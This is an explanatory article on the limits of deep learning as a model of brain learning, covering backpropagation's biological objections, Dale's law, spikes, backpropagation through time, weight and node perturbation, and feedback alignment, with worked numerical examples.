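# Limits of deep learning as a model of the brain: backpropagation, one-shot learning and catastrophic forgetting

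## How deep networks learn, and the ways they can model a brain

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a layered network, often millions or billions of them, until the network performs a task well. The basic design comes from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that each brain cell could be treated as a logic device that is either on or off, and that a network of such devices could carry out simple calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts this history. Neuroscientists now use deep networks as models of the brain, especially of vision. Much of the debate over this use is about how the networks learn.

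### Artificial networks

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the adjustable strength of a connection), and adds up the results. In most modern networks, the neuron then passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Without that step, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer could.

Designers arrange these neurons in layers. An input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and an output layer gives the answer, such as a score for each possible label. The layers between them are called hidden layers, and a network with several hidden layers is called "deep". Most networks in vision research are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

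Training begins with a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* describes the loss as a landscape of hills and valleys, in which each setting of the weights is a location and learning means walking downhill. The gradient gives the slope: it is the list of numbers saying how much the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its own slope:

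Δw = −η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, w is a weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A network with a single weight of 0.5 turns an input of 2 into an output of 1. If the target output is 3 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4 and its slope with respect to the weight is −8. A learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.4, to 0.9, which brings the output to 1.8 and the loss down to 1.44. A learning rate of 0.3 would overshoot, raising the weight to 2.9, the output to 5.8 and the loss to 7.84. Real training repeats this kind of step many thousands of times, usually on small batches of examples.

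The slope is easy to find for one weight but not for a network with hidden layers, and researchers had no good way of training such networks until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the backpropagation algorithm in 1986. Backpropagation computes every weight's effect on the error by passing error signals backward from the output, layer by layer. People may supply the desired outputs as labels (supervised learning), or the training program may derive them from the data (self-supervised learning), for example by requiring two crops of the same photograph to produce similar activity.

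Researchers compare learning methods on a few standard image collections:

- MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and is easy by current standards.
- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks.
- ImageNet, in its most common version, contains about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and is much the hardest of these tests.

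### Neurons and synapses

A biological neuron collects signals through branches called dendrites and combines them in and around its cell body. If the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, where a spike usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A synapse's strength corresponds loosely to a weight in an artificial network. Etter (2025) points out in *The brain as a blueprint* that some biological neurons release excitatory chemicals and others inhibitory ones, whereas a typical artificial neuron can have both positive and negative outgoing weights.

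The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and it supports perception, movement and planning. Visual information about objects passes through cortical areas V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) in turn. Neurons in V1 respond to simple features such as edges, and neurons in IT respond to objects. The most abundant cortical neuron is the pyramidal neuron, which has two separate sets of dendrites. The basal dendrites branch out near the cell body, while the apical dendrite is a long upper branch that receives much of the feedback from other brain areas. The hippocampus is a curved structure beneath the cortex of the temporal lobe, and people who lose it can no longer form new memories of events.

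Synapses change with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after certain patterns of activity, and long-term depression is a lasting decrease. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the best-known rule for such changes, often paraphrased as "neurons that fire together, wire together". In its simplest form, the change in a synapse is η × x × y, where η is the learning rate, x is the activity of the sending neuron and y is that of the receiving one.

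In a later refinement, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, simulated this rule with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so two spikes 20 milliseconds apart produce about 37% of the maximum change. Both this rule and the one it refines are local, meaning they change a connection using only signals available at that connection.

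### The credit assignment problem

Neither rule depends on whether the behaviour that followed was successful. Suppose someone reaches for a cup and misses. A vast number of synapses contributed to the movement, some of them in visual areas many steps away from the muscles. Whether strengthening one of those synapses would have helped depends on the neurons it drives, the neurons those drive in turn, and the strength of every connection along the way, none of which is available at the synapse.

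The credit assignment problem is to work out how each connection should change so that the whole network does better. Etter compares it to deciding which moves did most to win or lose a game of chess. Backpropagation gives every weight targeted information about mistakes at the output, which Hebb's rule does not give to neurons deep inside a network. This is why backpropagation interests neuroscientists even when they doubt that neurons could run it.

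### Three separate claims

Discussions of deep learning and the brain often conflate three claims: that a trained network's internal activity resembles the brain's, that the brain learns by the same rule as the network, and that machines trained this way are limited in what they can do. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for or against the others.

The resemblance has good support in vision. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex while monkeys viewed 5,760 images of objects from eight categories against cluttered backgrounds. For each site, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's output units to the responses to some of the images, then tested its predictions on the rest. Across thousands of candidate networks, those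 that categorised objects better also predicted IT responses better. The correlation was 0.78 among networks the team had optimised for categorisation and 0.55 among randomly chosen ones.

They then built a larger network that matched human performance on the recognition tasks. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the variation that is not noise), nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. They had used no neural data to build the network. A hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of the category labels predicted IT less well, so the match was not just a result of both systems sorting objects into categories.

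That left about half of the explainable variance unaccounted for, and the resemblance is less consistent in other areas. In *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023) found that, across many published networks, those with higher recognition accuracy did not tend to explain V1 or V2 better. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that as models and datasets grow, the match to behaviour keeps improving but the match to neural activity levels off. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports the same levelling-off across several kinds of brain recording.

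Even a perfect match would not show that the brain learns by backpropagation, because different learning procedures can produce similar activity. In the first experiments of the 2014 study, for example, Yamins and colleagues drew the filter weights at random and searched over 57 other settings, such as the number of layers and the firing thresholds. They still found the link between a network's performance and its match to IT, although no error signals had travelled backward through the filters.

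Stronger evidence comes from a more recent study, *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026), which split a convolutional network into three stages, representing V1, V2 and V4, and gave each stage its own objective. The network trained on short artificial videos made by gradually shifting and zooming ImageNet photographs. Each stage had to keep its activity steady within a video and distinct between videos, and no error signal passed between stages. This network predicted the activity of monkey neurons in all three areas better than a comparable network trained to name objects through end-to-end backpropagation. Letting gradients flow between the stages made the predictions slightly worse. The experiment shows that brain-like activity does not require an error signal running through the whole network. It does not show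 that cortex learns without gradients, because the network still used them within each stage and was much less accurate on ImageNet.

Leutenegger trained one small network design on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation and with three rules closer to biology, then compared the networks with human brain scans. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 38.8% to 75.0%, yet in an object-selective region of visual cortex, no trained version matched the scans significantly better than another. This is weak evidence, since the scans came from three people and were not very reliable. The study's main result was that an untrained network matched V1 better than the one trained with backpropagation. That result reversed when a later analysis standardised the network's units, so comparisons of this kind can depend on how the analysis is done.

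Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, tested whether a network's gradients predict brain responses in the order backpropagation would suggest. They reasoned that if error signals travel back down the visual areas as neural activity, gradients should match brain responses after forward activity does, starting with the deepest layer and ending with the shallowest. Forward activity matched brain responses in the expected order, from shallow layers to deep ones. The gradients also predicted brain activity, and in higher visual areas they explained some that forward activity did not. But the gradients of all layers matched best at the same moment, and their arrangement across the cortex tended, if anything, to run opposite to that of forward activity. The spatial correlations were small (0.35 for forward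 activity, −0.27 for gradients), and the participants were looking at photographs, not practising a new skill. The finding counts against one version of backpropagation in the brain, in which errors descend as a separate wave of activity, but other versions remain possible.

Some evidence points the other way. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) compared three monkeys that had learned to tell eight objects apart with three that had not. Recording sites in the trained monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex were 63% more selective for objects. The team then used gradient descent to train 660 versions of existing vision networks on the same images. Of these, 208 performed about as well as the monkeys, and 59 of the 208 reproduced the change in IT on all three of the study's measures. Those 59 also best predicted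 changes that nobody had trained for, such as how clearly IT activity conveyed an object's size. So gradient descent can predict the result of learning in IT, but the study doesn't establish how synapses produce that result. The researchers write that several learning algorithms fit their data and that gradient descent "may not mirror biological learning mechanisms".

A reason to doubt that brains use backpropagation is not a reason to expect little of artificial networks, for which it remains the standard training method. On 2 December 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released a counterexample, found by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The formal proof passed three independent proof checkers in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant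 subspace problem* (2026).

There are three main objections to deep networks as models of how brains learn. First, neurons seem to have no way to run backpropagation, as Francis Crick argued in 1989. Second, networks trained with backpropagation tend to need many examples where a person may need only one. Third, a network that learns a new task can forget how to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

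## What backpropagation requires and what neurons can supply

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus. Under this rule, when one quantity affects another through a series of steps, the overall effect is the product of the effects at each step. A computer can do the multiplications easily because it has access to every weight and every neuron's activity, but a synapse has access only to the signals that reach it. Most of the biological objections to backpropagation start from this difference.

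### Deriving the algorithm

Consider a network with n layers. Let h₀ be the list of input values, Wₗ the table of weights leading into layer l, and f the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its summed input. In the forward pass, the network computes each layer from the one below it:

aₗ = Wₗ hₗ₋₁

hₗ = f(aₗ)

Here aₗ is the list of summed inputs to layer l, and hₗ is the list of resulting activities. The last layer's activities, hₙ, are the output. Suppose the loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target t. With the half included, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is simply hₙ − t.

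Each neuron has an error signal, δ, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that neuron's summed input rises. For the output layer it is

δₙ = (hₙ − t) ⊙ f′(aₙ)

where f′ is the slope of f and ⊙ means multiplying neuron by neuron. A neuron in an earlier layer affects the loss only through the neurons it drives. To get its error signal, the algorithm takes the error signal of each neuron it drives, multiplies it by the connecting weight, adds up the results and scales the sum by the neuron's own slope:

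δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aₗ)

The ᵀ stands for "transpose", which is the same table of weights read in the opposite direction, from receiving neurons to sending ones. Starting at the output and applying this formula layer by layer gives an error signal for every neuron. The weights then change by

ΔWₗ = −η δₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ

For a single connection, this is −η times the receiving neuron's error signal times the sending neuron's activity.

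Backpropagation is popular because it takes little computation. One could instead nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network to measure the change in the loss, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs for every example. According to *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019), computation grows in proportion to the number of weights with backpropagation, and up to the square of that number with classic numerical methods.

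### A network with two weights

A simple example is a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output neuron, all linear, so that f′ is always 1. The input is 1, the weight into the hidden neuron is w₁ = 0.5, the weight from the hidden neuron to the output is w₂ = 2, and the target is 2. The hidden neuron's activity is 0.5 and the output is 1, so the error is −1.

- For w₂, the sending activity is 0.5 and the error signal is −1, so the update is +0.5η.
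- For w₁, the error signal first has to pass back through w₂, which turns it into −1 × 2 = −2. The sending activity is 1, so the update is +2η.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.7 and 2.05, and the output rises from 1 to 1.435.

The update to w₁ depends on w₂, the strength of a different synapse on a different neuron. If w₂ were −2, the output would be −1, the error would be −3, and the correct update to w₁ would be −6η. The input would still be 1 and the hidden neuron's activity would still be 0.5, but w₁ would now have to fall instead of rise. No rule that uses only those two activities, as Hebb's does, can get both cases right.

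### Crick's objection and its later forms

Neuroscientists objected to backpropagation almost as soon as it appeared. Stephen Grossberg pointed out that every neuron would need precise information about the synapses downstream of it. Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, complained that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". According to *Backprop Diffusion*, one of his points was that error signals would have to travel rapidly back along axons from the synapses at their far ends. Axons normally carry spikes the other way. Crick concluded that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation" (quoted in Quanta Magazine).

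In *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, Whittington and Bogacz (2019) reduced the case against backpropagation in the brain to three issues: artificial networks do not represent errors locally, they use the same weights in both directions, and their neurons are unrealistic. In *Backpropagation and the brain*, Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020) noted that feedback connections are everywhere in the cortex and asked how they could deliver the error signals that strict backpropagation requires.

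In the master's thesis *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) sets out four tests that a biologically plausible learning method should pass. Each neuron should compute using only input from the neurons connected to it. Each synapse should change only according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, perhaps along with a chemical signal that reaches the whole network. The method should need little outside control over where and when information flows, and its wiring should be compatible with anatomy. Textbook backpropagation fails most of these tests, but some failures look easier to repair than others.

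### Weight transport

The recursion uses every forward weight a second time, in the backward direction. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2023) explains that chemical synapses cannot do this because neurotransmitters and receptors allow information to flow only one way. The brain would need a separate feedback connection of equal strength for each forward one. In the two-weight network, the feedback connection would need a strength of exactly 2, and would have to change to 2.05 as soon as w₂ did. Researchers call this requirement weight transport. Daniel Yamins told Quanta that a neuron's learning rule may use that neuron's own synaptic weights, but not those of any other neuron.

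Pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than expected by chance. But Whittington and Bogacz note that the return connection is sometimes missing, and Scardecchia adds that when both connections exist, they do not match precisely in strength or sign. So the cortex almost certainly does not use strict weight transport.

A lack of matching forward and backward connections may not rule out something like backpropagation in the brain. Networks can learn some tasks well even when errors travel back through fixed random connections, a method called feedback alignment. How accurate the feedback must be to push the weights in a useful direction depends on the task and the depth of the network.

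### Error signals at the synapse

Backpropagation's update resembles Hebb's rule. Hebb's rule multiplies the sending neuron's activity by the receiving neuron's activity, while backpropagation multiplies it by the receiving neuron's error signal. If that error signal were physically present in the receiving neuron, a synapse could make the right change using a local rule.

The neurons in an ordinary artificial network compute only in the forward direction, and a separate program works out the errors. Whittington and Bogacz treat this as the main historical criticism of backpropagation as a model of the brain, and devote most of their review to it.

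In *A Theory of Local Learning*, Baldi and Sadowski (2015) argue that a deep network cannot reach a minimum of its error by learning unless some channel carries information about the targets to the deep weights. This channel could run backward along the forward connections or take a separate path. They found no direct evidence that the brain uses the same physical connections in both directions, but thought it could not be ruled out entirely.

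A chemical such as dopamine, which reaches huge numbers of synapses at once, could carry the error signal. But Whittington and Bogacz report that learning from a single global error signal is slow and scales badly with network size. The more promising models give each neuron its own error signal. This signal could be activity in dedicated error neurons, a voltage in the apical dendrite, or a change over time in the neuron's own firing. All of these are physically possible, so the objection no longer holds in principle and now depends on what feedback individual neurons actually receive.

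### Negative errors, and neurons with a fixed sign

The hidden neuron in the example has an error signal of −2, but neurons can't fire at a negative rate. The neuron could represent a negative number by firing below a baseline rate, but if that baseline is low, the rate can't fall far. The error signal also has to arrive without changing the forward activity, because the update to w₂ depends on the hidden neuron's original value of 0.5. In the cortex, feedback often does change activity. For example, when a monkey fixes its gaze on an object, the neurons that represent the object become more active.

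Another obstacle is Dale's law, which, in the form modellers use, holds that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. A weight in an artificial network can change from positive to negative during training, but a biological synapse cannot switch from excitatory to inhibitory. Pyramidal neurons, which carry most signals between cortical areas, are excitatory, so any subtraction has to go through nearby inhibitory neurons.

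Networks can obey Dale's law and still perform well. *Diffusing Blame* (2026) describes a 2016 method that builds each weight from a trainable positive strength and a fixed sign. It also describes networks from 2021, with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations, that learned about as well as standard ones. However, most such networks obey Dale's law only in the forward direction. They still train with ordinary gradients, so their learning signals violate it.

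Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, applied the constraint to both directions. They replaced each hidden neuron with a small circuit that has two non-negative outputs, "on" and "off". With inputs of 5 and 3, the on output is 2 and the off output is 0. Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs. The retina uses a similar arrangement, in which some cells respond to increases in light and others to decreases.

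Feedback travels through paired populations as well. Activity in one population strengthens a synapse, and activity in the other weakens it:

Δw = η × x × (δ⁺ − δ⁻)

Here x is the sending neuron's activity, and δ⁺ and δ⁻ are the activities of the strengthening and weakening populations. For w₁ in the two-weight example, δ⁺ and δ⁻ could be 2 and 0, or 5 and 3. Abel and Ullman proved that if the feedback weights match the forward weights, the difference between the two populations equals backpropagation's error signal in every layer. The sign is reversed from the convention above, so a positive value means "strengthen".

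The simulation results are consistent with the proof. On CIFAR-10, a small fully connected network using the local rule reached 56.5% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for the same network trained with ordinary backpropagation and 55.5% for a conventional network with the same number of hidden neurons. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder test with 200 classes, a convolutional version reached 42.3%, compared with 37.1% for a conventional network with the same number of hidden channels.

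These figures all come from networks whose forward and feedback weights matched. When the two sets of weights started out nearly unrelated, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 41.7%. Abel and Ullman's rule gives corresponding forward and feedback synapses the same update, which preserves an existing match but does not create one. The rule still worked well enough when the weights started close to a match, and when noise was added to the updates.

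The problem of signs now has a worked-out answer, which depends on a partial answer to weight transport. It also needs two feedback networks where other models need one. Abel and Ullman cite an estimate that primate cortex has about twice as many top-down connections as bottom-up ones. That is consistent with their design, but many other designs could also use the extra connections.

### Separate phases

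Backpropagation runs forward, stops, runs backward and then changes the weights. Ororbia, Mali and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning*, break this into several requirements:

- **Forward locking:** no layer can compute its activity until all the layers before it have finished.
- **Backward locking:** no layer can compute its error signal or change its weights until the layers after it have computed their error signals.
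- **Different computations:** the forward pass transmits information about the input, while the backward pass produces gradients.

Each layer has to store its activity from the forward pass while it waits for the error. If the next input to the two-weight network drove the hidden neuron from 0.5 to 3 before the error arrived, the update to w₂ would be 3η instead of 0.5η, because it would combine the error from one input with the activity from another.

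Scardecchia contrasts this coordination with the cortex, which operates continuously and has no common clock. Etter makes the related point that backpropagation separates training from use, which brains probably do not do. Forward locking alone seems a weaker objection, because visual signals also take time to pass from V1 to inferior temporal cortex, and a later area cannot respond to an image before any signal has reached it. Matching a delayed error with the activity that caused it is the harder problem.

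One solution is for the neuron's activity to change when the target arrives, so that the difference between its activity before and after serves as the error. The synapse then needs to change in opposite directions in the two periods, or at least to stop changing when there is no target. Whittington and Bogacz point out that this requires a control signal to mark which period the network is in, and that nobody knows whether such a signal exists. Brain rhythms, such as the theta rhythm in the hippocampus, might provide it.

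Predictive coding, a scheme in which neurons settle to reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual activity, does not need the control signal because the same rules apply whether or not a target is present. Without a target, the errors settle to zero and no learning takes place. But the standard version pairs every ordinary neuron with its own error neuron, and Whittington and Bogacz know of no evidence for such one-to-one connections in the neocortex. The objection about phases therefore remains, since each model that avoids it depends on an anatomical assumption that still needs to be confirmed.

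### Spikes

The recursion multiplies by f′, the slope of each neuron's response. An artificial neuron with a smooth response has a slope everywhere. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so its response is a step, with a slope that is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else. Multiplying by that zero would wipe out the error signal.

Engineers get around this by replacing the step with a smooth curve during the backward pass and using the curve's slope, called a surrogate gradient. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) reports that the spiking networks that scale best depend on this technique. Surrogate gradients show that a network of spiking neurons can learn a difficult task, but the backpropagation is still done by the computer, not by the neurons.

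Lillicrap and colleagues offer a more biological answer. A train of spikes is often a noisy version of an underlying firing rate that can change smoothly. If errors take the form of changes in this rate, a synapse needs to compare the receiving neuron's firing just before and just after each incoming spike, which is roughly what spike-timing-dependent plasticity does. When the receiving neuron is speeding up, more of its spikes fall after the incoming spike than before it, so on average the synapse strengthens. When the neuron is slowing down, the synapse weakens. Any single estimate of the rate change is very noisy, but gradient descent can work with very noisy estimates as long as they are not biased in one direction.

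O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, accepts that synapses respond to changes in activity but rejects this explanation. The classic timing rule came from experiments with isolated pairs of spikes about a second apart, and O'Reilly argues that it does not hold for the denser activity of a working brain. O'Reilly proposes instead that two enzymes inside the synapse track its recent activity at different speeds, and that competition between them determines whether it strengthens or weakens. The two accounts disagree about the chemistry, but both give spiking neurons a way to convey a gradual change, so spikes look like one of the less serious objections.

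### The source of the target

Every calculation so far has assumed a target, which a person supplies in supervised training. Pieter Roelfsema, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, told Quanta that "there is no teacher in the brain" to tell each neuron in the motor cortex whether it should be on or off.

Sometimes a teacher outside the brain supplies the right answer, though children also learn a great deal without being corrected. Whittington and Bogacz give the example of a child who misnames a letter and hears a parent say the right name. The correct sound could act as a target for the child's speech areas, and the error might lie in visual areas, speech areas or the connections between them.

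Lillicrap and colleagues answer that targets do not have to be labels. A network can learn by predicting one part of an image from the rest, a sound from a picture, or the next moment from the last one. In the third case, the target arrives by itself a moment later. Whittington and Bogacz add that this also helps with the problem of phases, because if the next moment always arrives, the network needs no special signal to show that a target is present.

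O'Reilly proposes a circuit for such predictions. The pulvinar, part of a relay station deep in the brain called the thalamus, receives many ordinary inputs from higher cortical areas and a few unusually strong ones from lower areas. The ordinary inputs would produce a prediction in the pulvinar. The strong inputs come from cells that fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, and each burst would briefly replace the prediction with what actually happened. Connections from the pulvinar back to the cortex would then spread the prediction and the outcome, one after the other, and the difference between them would be the error.

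Prediction makes up fairly well for the lack of a teacher in perception, but it helps less with skilled action. Someone who reaches for a cup and misses can see that their hand went to the wrong place, but this does not show what each neuron in the motor cortex should have done. The person may have only a rough sense of success or failure to learn from, which carries much less information than a target for each neuron would.

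### Backpropagation through time

A feedforward network responds to one input and is finished. Brains deal with speech, movement and other things that unfold over time, and an error may come from something that happened much earlier. Artificial networks can handle such sequences with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's activity back into itself at the next moment:

aₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ

hₜ = f(aₜ)

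Here xₜ is the input at time t, U contains the input weights and W contains the recurrent weights. Backpropagation through time treats each moment as a separate layer, with the same weights in every layer. A sequence of 1,000 steps becomes a network 1,000 layers deep. The error signals start at the last moment and run backward:

δₜ = eₜ + (Wᵀ δₜ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aₜ)

where eₜ is the part of the error signal that comes from the output at time t itself. The change in W is −η times the sum, over all moments, of δₜ hₜ₋₁ᵀ.

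A single linear neuron that feeds back to itself with a weight of 0.5 shows the difficulty. It receives an input of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, so its activity goes 1, 0.5, 0.25. If the target at the third step is 1, the error is −0.75. The algorithm multiplies this error by the activity at step two to get the third step's contribution to the gradient, −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375. It then passes the error back one step through the weight, which gives −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375, and multiplies the result by the activity at step one, which is 1, to get a second contribution of −0.375. The total gradient is −0.75, so the weight should rise by 0.75η, where η is the learning rate.

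By the time the error arrives, the neuron's activity is 0.25. The calculation uses that number only to find the error. The rest of it uses the earlier values, 0.5 and 1, which are lost unless something has stored them. If a brain tracked activity in 10-millisecond steps, it would need to store 6,000 values per neuron for one minute of experience, then go through them in reverse order while the person carried on listening or moving.

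This version of the algorithm is the hardest to defend as biology, because it has all the earlier problems and also requires every neuron to keep a long, exact memory. Lillicrap and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic, write that it is "much harder to see" how the cortex could implement it. They suspect the cortex uses approximations. One candidate is the eligibility trace, a fading record that each synapse keeps of its recent activity. Another is a fast, temporary change in synaptic strengths that stores recent patterns of activity across many neurons. The cortex could then recall a relevant earlier pattern by association, without going back through every moment in between.

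Neither proposal computes the exact gradient in general, and how much inaccuracy the brain could tolerate is an open question. In machine learning, these approximations have not replaced backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad find that network designs have diversified considerably, but the largest systems still train with backpropagation, backpropagation through time or close relatives.

### Approximating the algorithm without copying it

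The 2019 and 2020 reviews both accept that the brain does not run backpropagation as a computer does, but argue that neurons could arrive at similar weight changes by other means. Whittington and Bogacz even say that recent models "overrule the dogma" that the algorithm is too complicated for the brain. In these models, each neuron's error emerges from the activity of the network, and each synapse changes according to the two neurons it joins. The models they compare misclassify about 1.7% to 3% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, similar to ordinary artificial networks. This is good evidence that local rules can train a layered network. MNIST is an easy test, though, and provides little evidence about whether the same rules could train something as deep and varied as the cortex.

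Lillicrap and colleagues suggest that feedback changes the activity of lower layers, and that these changes can serve as error signals. In a simple case from their supplement, the output moves slightly toward the target, and feedback connections carry the changed output down to the layer below. They assume that the network has already learned feedback that would leave the lower layer unchanged if the output had not moved. Any change in the lower layer is therefore due only to the change in the output.

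In the two-weight network, suppose the output moves from 1 to 1.1. A feedback connection of strength 2 adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the hidden neuron, which rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Each synapse changes by its sending neuron's original activity times the change in its receiving neuron. The changes are 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for w₁ and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for w₂, exactly what backpropagation gives with a learning rate of 0.1. The network needs no negative firing rates or separate error signal to make these updates. For neurons with a curved response, the match holds only when the nudge to the output is small.

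In the example, the feedback strength has to equal w₂, so the approach still requires weight transport. The lower layer also needs well-trained feedback before the scheme can start, and the synapse has to compare activity before and after the nudge, which raises the question of timing again.

O'Reilly makes a stronger claim than either review does, that learning from changes in activity over time is the only current theory that works computationally, fits known circuits and is chemically plausible. Part of the argument is that only backpropagation has trained very capable networks, so the cortex must approximate it. Konrad Kording, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta he was optimistic for a similar reason, because backpropagation is useful and evolution tends to find useful things. This is suggestive, but artificial networks run on chips designed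 for large batches of identical operations, which Al Mubasher and Awad point out are better suited to global gradient methods than to sparse, local updates. A rule that performs badly on those chips might do better in tissue, where every synapse can change at once.

Many different mechanisms could count as "approximately backpropagation", so the individual models are easier to test than the general idea. Whittington and Bogacz note that the models' predictions differ. If the brain has dedicated error neurons, some cells should fire more when an expectation is violated, and researchers have seen such increases in visual cortex. If errors are changes in a neuron's activity over time, its overall firing rate may not reveal them. If the apical dendrite computes the error, the evidence should be in the dendrite, and possibly in bursts of spikes from the same cell.

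## Learning from a reward signal or from inexact feedback connections

The simplest alternative to backpropagation sends every synapse the same number, a measure of how well the whole network just performed. Dopamine might carry such a signal, but one shared number does not show which synapses helped. An alternative closer to backpropagation keeps a separate signal for each neuron and drops only the requirement that feedback connections exactly match the forward ones.

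### One reward for every synapse

A network can learn by trial and error which changes improve its performance. *On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning* describes a procedure that disturbs the neurons' activity, or uses the noise already in it, then checks whether performance goes up or down and adjusts the weights accordingly.

Weight perturbation does this to the connections themselves. Every weight temporarily shifts by a small random amount ξ, the network runs again on the same input, and each weight then changes by

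Δw = −η × (L′ − L) × ξ / σ²

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss without the shifts, L′ is the loss with them, and σ² is the variance of the shifts. Each synapse needs only its own ξ and the shared difference L′ − L.

In the two-weight network from the previous section, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 2, the output is 1 and the target is 2. If w₁ shifts up by 0.01 and w₂ shifts down by 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.015, so the rule raises w₁ and lowers w₂. Lowering w₂ is a mistake because it increases the loss, but raising w₁ reduces the loss by more. Averaged over all four combinations of up and down shifts, such mistakes cancel, and the rule raises w₁ four times as much as w₂, which is the same ratio that backpropagation gives.

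The estimate is therefore right on average, but any single trial can be badly wrong, and this gets worse as the network grows. With a million weights, the effect of one shift is masked by the effects of all the others. Node perturbation reduces the problem by adding noise to each neuron's summed input instead of to each weight. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights but only 1,000 summed inputs. According to *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025), the time needed to estimate the gradient grows in proportion to the number of things perturbed. *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks* finds that, in a single-layer linear network, node perturbation is slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of output neurons, and weight perturbation is slower still.

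Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, give an approximate formula for the accuracy of such estimates. After k random perturbations of a layer with n neurons, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is on average

k / (k + n + 1)

For a layer of 1,000 neurons, one perturbation gives an estimate about 88 degrees away from the true gradient, barely better than a random direction, which would be about 90 degrees away. A thousand perturbations reduce the angle to about 45 degrees. A layer of a million neurons would need a million perturbations to reach the same angle.

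Weight perturbation works on easy problems, given enough trials. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, reports that a network with one hidden layer trained this way reached about 97% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 97.5% to 98% for backpropagation. Training took about 450,000 updates with 10,000 images each, or 75,000 passes through the training set. After ten passes, weight perturbation had reached 90.2% and backpropagation 97.4%. With five hidden layers, weight perturbation reached 73.1% after ten passes.

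These numbers are evidence against a shared reward being the brain's only teaching signal for large networks. A person practising a tennis serve gets one outcome per attempt and can't make billions of attempts. Researchers have found ways to learn more from each trial. For example, *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports that removing correlations between the inputs to each layer greatly speeds up learning. But a signal specific to each neuron avoids the problem, because the neuron no longer has to separate its own contribution from those of other neurons.

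### Feedback alignment

Backpropagation computes those specific signals by sending errors back through Wᵀ, the forward weights read in reverse. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced Wᵀ with a table of random numbers, B, that never changes:

δₗ = (Bₗ₊₁ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aₗ)

A method called feedback alignment changes only the feedback synapses used in backpropagation. These synapses use no information about the forward weights and do not change during training.

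Random feedback can work because, as Lillicrap and colleagues point out, a teaching signal does not have to be exact. If it lies within 90 degrees of backpropagation's signal, a small enough step still reduces the loss. Random feedback starts at about 90 degrees, so at first it is nearly useless to the hidden layer, but the forward weights change during training until the feedback becomes informative.

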